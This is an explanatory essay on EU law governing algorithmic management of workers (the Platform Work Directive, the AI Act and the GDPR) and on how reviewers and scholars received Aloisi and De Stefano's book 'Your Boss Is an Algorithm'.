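Governments that transpose the directive late may be fined. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for transposing another directive, on whistleblowers, late, as Simet and Bacciarelli point out. Transposition also carries a risk for workers, since unions told Stawiska's outlet, EUobserver, that some countries planned to weaken their existing labour laws. The directive forbids governments from using it as a reason to lower protection.

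### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024. The Act applies to employers of every kind and regulates AI systems according to their risk. The version the Council of the EU published describes AI as a tool for people, which is close to the idea of "human in command".

The EU's AI Act classes many uses of AI at work as high-risk. These include selecting job applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, assigning tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring or evaluating performance. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, check their data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Employers must assign trained people to that oversight and inform workers and their representatives before using a system. People significantly affected by a decision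 can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

These requirements could cover the rider's platform whatever her contract calls her. But the act does not require a human to take the final decision, so it protects her less than the directive on this point. It might not even apply to her case, because its definition of AI excludes simple programs that follow rules people wrote, such as one that closes every account rated below 4.5. De Stefano has remarked that many workplace algorithms are rudimentary applications, so the act may not cover them. The GDPR and the directive apply to automated decisions even without AI.

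The AI Act's high-risk rules on employment were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the act that year and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Since 2 February 2025, the act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

The table compares the three laws with what Aloisi and De Stefano proposed.

| Proposal | GDPR | Platform Work Directive | AI Act |
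|---|---|---|---|
| Less dependence on employment status | Mostly met, but Article 88 concerns employees | Met for data and human decisions, not for safety | Largely met for high-risk systems |
| Human in command | Partly met, with exceptions | Met for account closures, partly for other decisions | Partly met through human oversight |
| Negotiating the algorithm | Allowed but not required | Consultation required, bargaining encouraged | Information only |
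| Discrimination and safety law | Left mainly to other laws | Partly met, with safety duties only towards employees | Partly met through suppliers' duties |

None of the three makes employers reach an agreement with workers before they use the software.

### Would transparency change anything?

Writers on workplace struggle, including Craig Gent, doubt that rules like these address the main problem. Gent's book *Cyberboss* examines algorithmic management in warehouses and delivery work. In *Managed by robots*, a review of the book, Phipps raises the objection that campaigning for transparency may distract unions, because knowing more about an algorithm may not reduce exploitation.

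For example, Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage. A rider on that income would gain little from learning exactly how the app weighs her ratings, and much more from employee status, which would entitle her to the minimum wage. So the objection is stronger against transparency than against regulation in general.

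Minotakis and Faras, in *Nothing Is Inevitable But Class Struggle*, argue that conflict between workers and employers determines whether and how new technology enters the workplace. Their main example is a strike at the Greek delivery platform Efood, which they regard as evidence that workers can change how a company uses algorithms. They consider the AI Act tactically useful. They also observe that platforms refuse to disclose their algorithms even when workers win other concessions. This suggests that disclosure might have some value in negotiations, although companies also have reason to keep their algorithms from competitors.

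De Stefano's case for collective rights answers part of the objection. He calls them "enabling rights" because they help workers to obtain and enforce all their others. A union with these rights can use information about the algorithm to bargain. If it knows the rating threshold, it can demand a lower one, or insist that the platform stop counting complaints about cold food on long trips, and it can call a strike if the platform refuses. Like his critics, De Stefano thinks that legal rules alone are not enough, but he sees a larger role for the law in helping workers to organise.

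Gent's account of how hard it is to organise is a more serious challenge. According to Phipps, workers start their shifts at different times and places, and some companies stagger their breaks. Software may fill the gaps during a strike or send the work elsewhere. Many of the larger unions have given up seeking recognition or settled for general agreements that do little about daily conditions.

The directive's private channel could help riders find one another, and a paid expert could help their representatives understand the system. Neither would give riders much bargaining power if the app can pass their orders to others within seconds. De Stefano expects the process to be slow and says it will take substantial spending on training for workers, managers and trade unionists.

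## How reviewers and other readers received the book

Gent and Phipps doubt how much legal rules can achieve. Jay Killoran and Andrew Park, who reviewed *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* itself, are convinced that governments must regulate, but think Aloisi and De Stefano ask too little of companies. Much of the other commentary is praise that the publisher selected, so readers can learn little from it about what the reviewers disliked.

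### Endorsements and academic reviews

Booksellers' pages for *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* list endorsements together with extracts from reviews. Two of the endorsements are by law professors who specialize in the subject. Jeremias Adams-Prassl of Oxford calls the book "magisterial", and Veena Dubal of the University of California calls it "an indispensable resource". Publishers usually ask for endorsements from people they expect to like a book, and Adams-Prassl had written an article with Aloisi and De Stefano in 2020.

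The extracts from reviews also need some care. The one from Killoran and Park describes the book as "an important contribution" but leaves out their criticism, and the other extracts may leave out objections too.

Corazza (2021) reviewed the Italian edition within a year of its publication. *L'umanità dell'algoritmo* ("The Humanity of the Algorithm") is a five-page review in an Italian journal of labour law and industrial relations. Her references include a German ruling on the status of platform workers, an American bill to strengthen the right to organise, and an article on the union campaign at Amazon. She also cites her own work on *caporalato*, the Italian system in which gangmasters recruit and control labourers, many of them immigrants. The references show which debates she connected with the book, but not what she thought of it. The following year, Corazza and Aloisi wrote together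 about remote work from southern Italy.

Zoé Bernicchia-Freeman reviewed *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* in the Osgoode Hall Law Journal in October 2023. The review begins by comparing two covers of the German magazine Der Spiegel. On the first, from March 1964, a six-armed robot runs an assembly line while the worker it has displaced throws up his hands. On the second, published more than fifty years later, a robot arm pulls an office worker away from his computer. The comparison suits the book, whose first chapter treats the end of work as an old and exaggerated fear. In the publisher's extract from the review, Bernicchia-Freeman calls the book "an enjoyable read from cover to cover" and recommends it to people in all professions. De Stefano teaches at the law school that publishes the journal.

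In the publisher's extract from a 2024 review in the Industrial Law Journal, Qingqin Zhang credits Aloisi and De Stefano with raising important concerns in *Your Boss Is an Algorithm*, among them the inequality that AI and automation could worsen. Only subscribers can read the full review. The publisher also quotes a reviewer in the journal Labor History, whom it does not name, who found the book "exquisitely written" and valuable to lawyers and labour economists.

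Prakriti Dasgupta wrote a three-page review of *Your Boss Is an Algorithm* for the British Journal of Industrial Relations in 2023. The publisher's list doesn't quote the review, but that isn't evidence that Dasgupta disliked the book.

### Do Aloisi and De Stefano let companies off too lightly?

Killoran and Park reviewed the book in Organization Studies, online in September 2024 and in print in 2025. They write as scholars of organisations rather than of law, and they discuss the book's argument in some detail.

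Killoran and Park write that Aloisi and De Stefano begin with the case for more automation. Its supporters say that it encourages innovation, that software avoids the biases of human managers, and that a basic income could support people through periods of unemployment. Killoran and Park think these arguments lead people to accept worse conditions for gig workers as inevitable. They report that Aloisi and De Stefano reject this view and want to protect human rights by limiting the use of such software.

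Killoran and Park draw the lesson that a sudden event can change how organisations manage people. During the pandemic, many employees who lost secure jobs took up gig work. Remote work became normal, and employers turned to software to supervise people they could no longer see.

Aloisi and De Stefano also warn that employers can now combine data ranging from fingerprints and webcam video to workers' writing and finances, and use it to predict how likely an employee is to quit. They say this could lead to discrimination if, for instance, an employer refuses to train someone because a program predicts she will leave.

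Killoran and Park also report an argument about basic income that adds to the one in De Stefano's essay. Aloisi and De Stefano suggest that people would still have to work to supplement the payment, so algorithms would still manage them. This depends on the size of the payment, since some people could live on a large one and leave jobs they disliked.

The reviewers liked the book's accessible style and personal anecdotes. They also liked that it does not treat algorithms as inherently bad, and contrasted this approach with "Kafkaesque" accounts of AI.

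Killoran and Park's summary of European law is less reliable. They write that the European Pillar of Social Rights established a directive giving gig workers equal treatment with employees, but the Pillar is a set of principles that the EU proclaimed in 2017, and the Platform Work Directive still reserves some protections for employees. They are right, though, that protection varies a great deal between EU countries.

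Their one criticism is that the book concentrates on governments and so "deemphasizes the agency and responsibility of the organization itself". They say a company that manages people by algorithm is responsible for buying surveillance tools and can't claim that competition forced it to. In their view, the company should obey the law and also design its management to protect workers' dignity, and its leaders should put human well-being before wealth.

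Suppose a call centre is choosing between two legal programs. One shows supervisors how long callers wait on average, and the other times each agent's toilet breaks. Killoran and Park would presumably say the company has a duty to choose the first, even though no law requires it.

De Stefano's 2020 essay already contained the basis of a reply. The call centre can give its agents orders because the law grants employers that authority, so the law should also limit it. He considers vague principles of "ethical AI" a weak check. If a company promises to respect dignity, it can decide for itself that timing toilet breaks is respectful, and an agent who disagrees may have nowhere to take her complaint.

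De Stefano's argument is a good answer to anyone who would rely on company ethics instead of law, but Killoran and Park want both. It explains why voluntary duties are not enough, but not why a book on algorithmic bosses should give them so little attention, since the law always leaves employers some choices. Under the Platform Work Directive, for example, a platform can still choose whether to give the person reviewing a closed account two minutes or twenty.

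Killoran and Park don't explain why a company would accept extra duties if its rivals did not. If one call centre can charge 5% less by timing its workers' breaks, a rival that doesn't time them may lose its contracts. A law that binds both companies removes this disadvantage.

The European survey linked platformisation to poorer jobs mainly in Central and Eastern Europe. This also fits De Stefano's view somewhat better, because managers' ethics are unlikely to differ so clearly by region, although the survey did not measure company ethics.

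The criticism also doesn't account for how much Aloisi and De Stefano would require of companies, which would have to bargain over their software and be legally responsible for its decisions. Aloisi and De Stefano don't trust companies to define that responsibility for themselves.

Aloisi and De Stefano have kept to this approach since. *AI at Work, Algorithmic Bosses, and the Ambivalence of Automation* (2025) calls for confronting "the socio-legal assumptions that sustain current forms of digital control". They want technology to serve workers as well as their managers.

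### General and policy readers

Zephyr Teachout discussed the book in The New York Review of Books a month after the English edition came out in print. Her article, *The Boss Will See You Now* (Teachout, 2022), also covered three other books, on Uber, Amazon and the power of private employers. Teachout is a law professor at Fordham University in New York and was then also an adviser to the state's attorney general.

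Teachout says one of the book's core arguments is that management techniques are spreading from gig work to ordinary employment, but Killoran and Park observe that its lessons about regulation mostly concern platform workers. Both can be right, because the book could make a claim about all workplaces while drawing its legal examples from platform work, where most of the disputes had arisen.

Teachout is most interested in pay. She reports that Aloisi and De Stefano expect employers to combine tracking tools from gig work with employment contracts that let wages vary. She quotes their list of monitoring products, which includes OccupEye, which records how long people are away from their workstations, and Interguard, which compiles a minute-by-minute timeline of what an employee does online and notifies managers of anything suspicious.

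Teachout concedes there may be "limited proof" that traditional employers use these tools to vary pay, but she concludes that tailor-made wages are coming to all workplaces. Her evidence comes mostly from people outside ordinary employment. An Uber driver's screenshots showed that he received $14 and Uber took $13 for one ride, while he received $6 and Uber took $9 for another. She also interviewed chicken farmers whose distributors keep all the data and pay them according to how they rank against one another.

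These cases show that a company can vary pay without explanation when only it has the data. They are weaker evidence about employees, whose contracts usually fix a wage. A supermarket that wanted to pay two cashiers differently each week would first have to change their contracts, and a union could resist that. Teachout accepts that unions or new laws could prevent such pay.

Her remedies overlap with those of Aloisi and De Stefano, but she gives a larger role to competition law. In an interview with Daniel Drake of the same magazine, she said that labour law makes it easier for workers to coordinate and that antitrust law makes it harder for capital to do so. She also wanted outright bans on some data collection, because workers who depend on an employer will nearly always consent to monitoring. She described American protections as "messy, weak, and unstable", and said that the only meaningful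 federal limit on surveillance by private employers is that they may not spy on union organising.

Technology policy groups had noticed the book before the English edition came out. Botta (2020), in *Presentazione del libro di Antonio Aloisi e Valerio De Stefano*, invited people to a two-hour online meeting with both authors on 18 December 2020. The Nexa Center for Internet & Society, a research centre at the Polytechnic University of Turin, organised it together with an institute for advanced studies in the same city.

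In August 2022 Aloisi and De Stefano appeared on the podcast In Our Tech Society, in the episode *Your Boss Is an Algorithm*. The episode divided its time among topics much as the book divides its space. The host first asked why more jobs had not already been automated, and the discussion of this took about seven minutes. The next twenty-two minutes covered the gig economy, its regulation and how innovation could benefit workers, and the episode ended with labour law.

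The website Competition Policy International also announced the book to competition lawyers. Its notice, Aloisi and De Stefano's *Introduction — Your Boss Is an Algorithm*, repeats the publisher's summary and gives no assessment. Such notices and events show that people who work on technology policy took an interest in the book, but they don't show that these readers agreed with it or that it changed any policy.

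### What later scholars have taken from it

Some scholars cite the book for the idea of the algorithmic boss but argue that algorithms have less power of their own than the phrase suggests.

Michele Molè, a doctoral researcher at the University of Groningen, cites the book in *Commodified, Outsourced Authority* (2024) when describing labour lawyers' growing attention to software that manages employees. He agrees that such software strengthens employers' control, but thinks legal scholars often overlook the companies that design and sell it. When he searched Amazon's online business-software marketplace for "workforce management", he found more than 400 products.

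One of Molè's examples is Cogito Dialog, which analyses the voices of call-centre staff and advises them on their tone. Its maker decides what data the program collects and how it assesses employees. An employer that buys the program remains responsible for decisions about staff, but may approve the program's assessments without fully understanding them. Molè calls such products "bosses-as-a-service" and argues that the employer has outsourced part of its authority to the seller.

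He bases this on the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm. Coase argued that firms exist partly because giving employees orders is cheaper than negotiating a separate contract for every task. The power to direct people therefore distinguished a firm from a market. According to Molè, employers can now buy some of that power on the market.

If Molè is right, an employer can gain control over its workers while losing some control over how it manages them. This is a problem for Killoran and Park as well as for De Stefano. A call centre cannot take full responsibility for a scoring method that the seller keeps secret, and a manager cannot properly approve its criteria under a human-in-command rule. The EU's AI Act partly addresses this by placing duties on suppliers as well as employers.

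*Unveiling 'Algorithm Governance'* (2024) adopts the book's idea that platforms are the new "bosses", then argues that algorithms alone cannot explain working conditions. Platforms also have to recruit from local labour markets, and they adapt their software to the types of contract national law allows.

The essay compares two food delivery companies in Belgium. Just Eat Takeaway hires its couriers as employees, mostly on hourly contracts and often through intermediaries, and uses ratings to decide who can become a "driver captain" with a stable job. Deliveroo pays self-employed couriers for each delivery. It benefits from a special Belgian status that lets people earn up to about €7,170 a year taxed at 10%, a much lower rate than employees pay.

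Just Eat Takeaway and Deliveroo both manage couriers by algorithm, but a poorly rated Just Eat Takeaway courier may miss a promotion, while a Deliveroo courier who gets no orders earns nothing. The comparison supports Aloisi and De Stefano's view that the effects of technology depend on the law. It also suggests that a legal presumption of employment, like the one in the Platform Work Directive, will have to account for intermediate categories such as the Belgian one.
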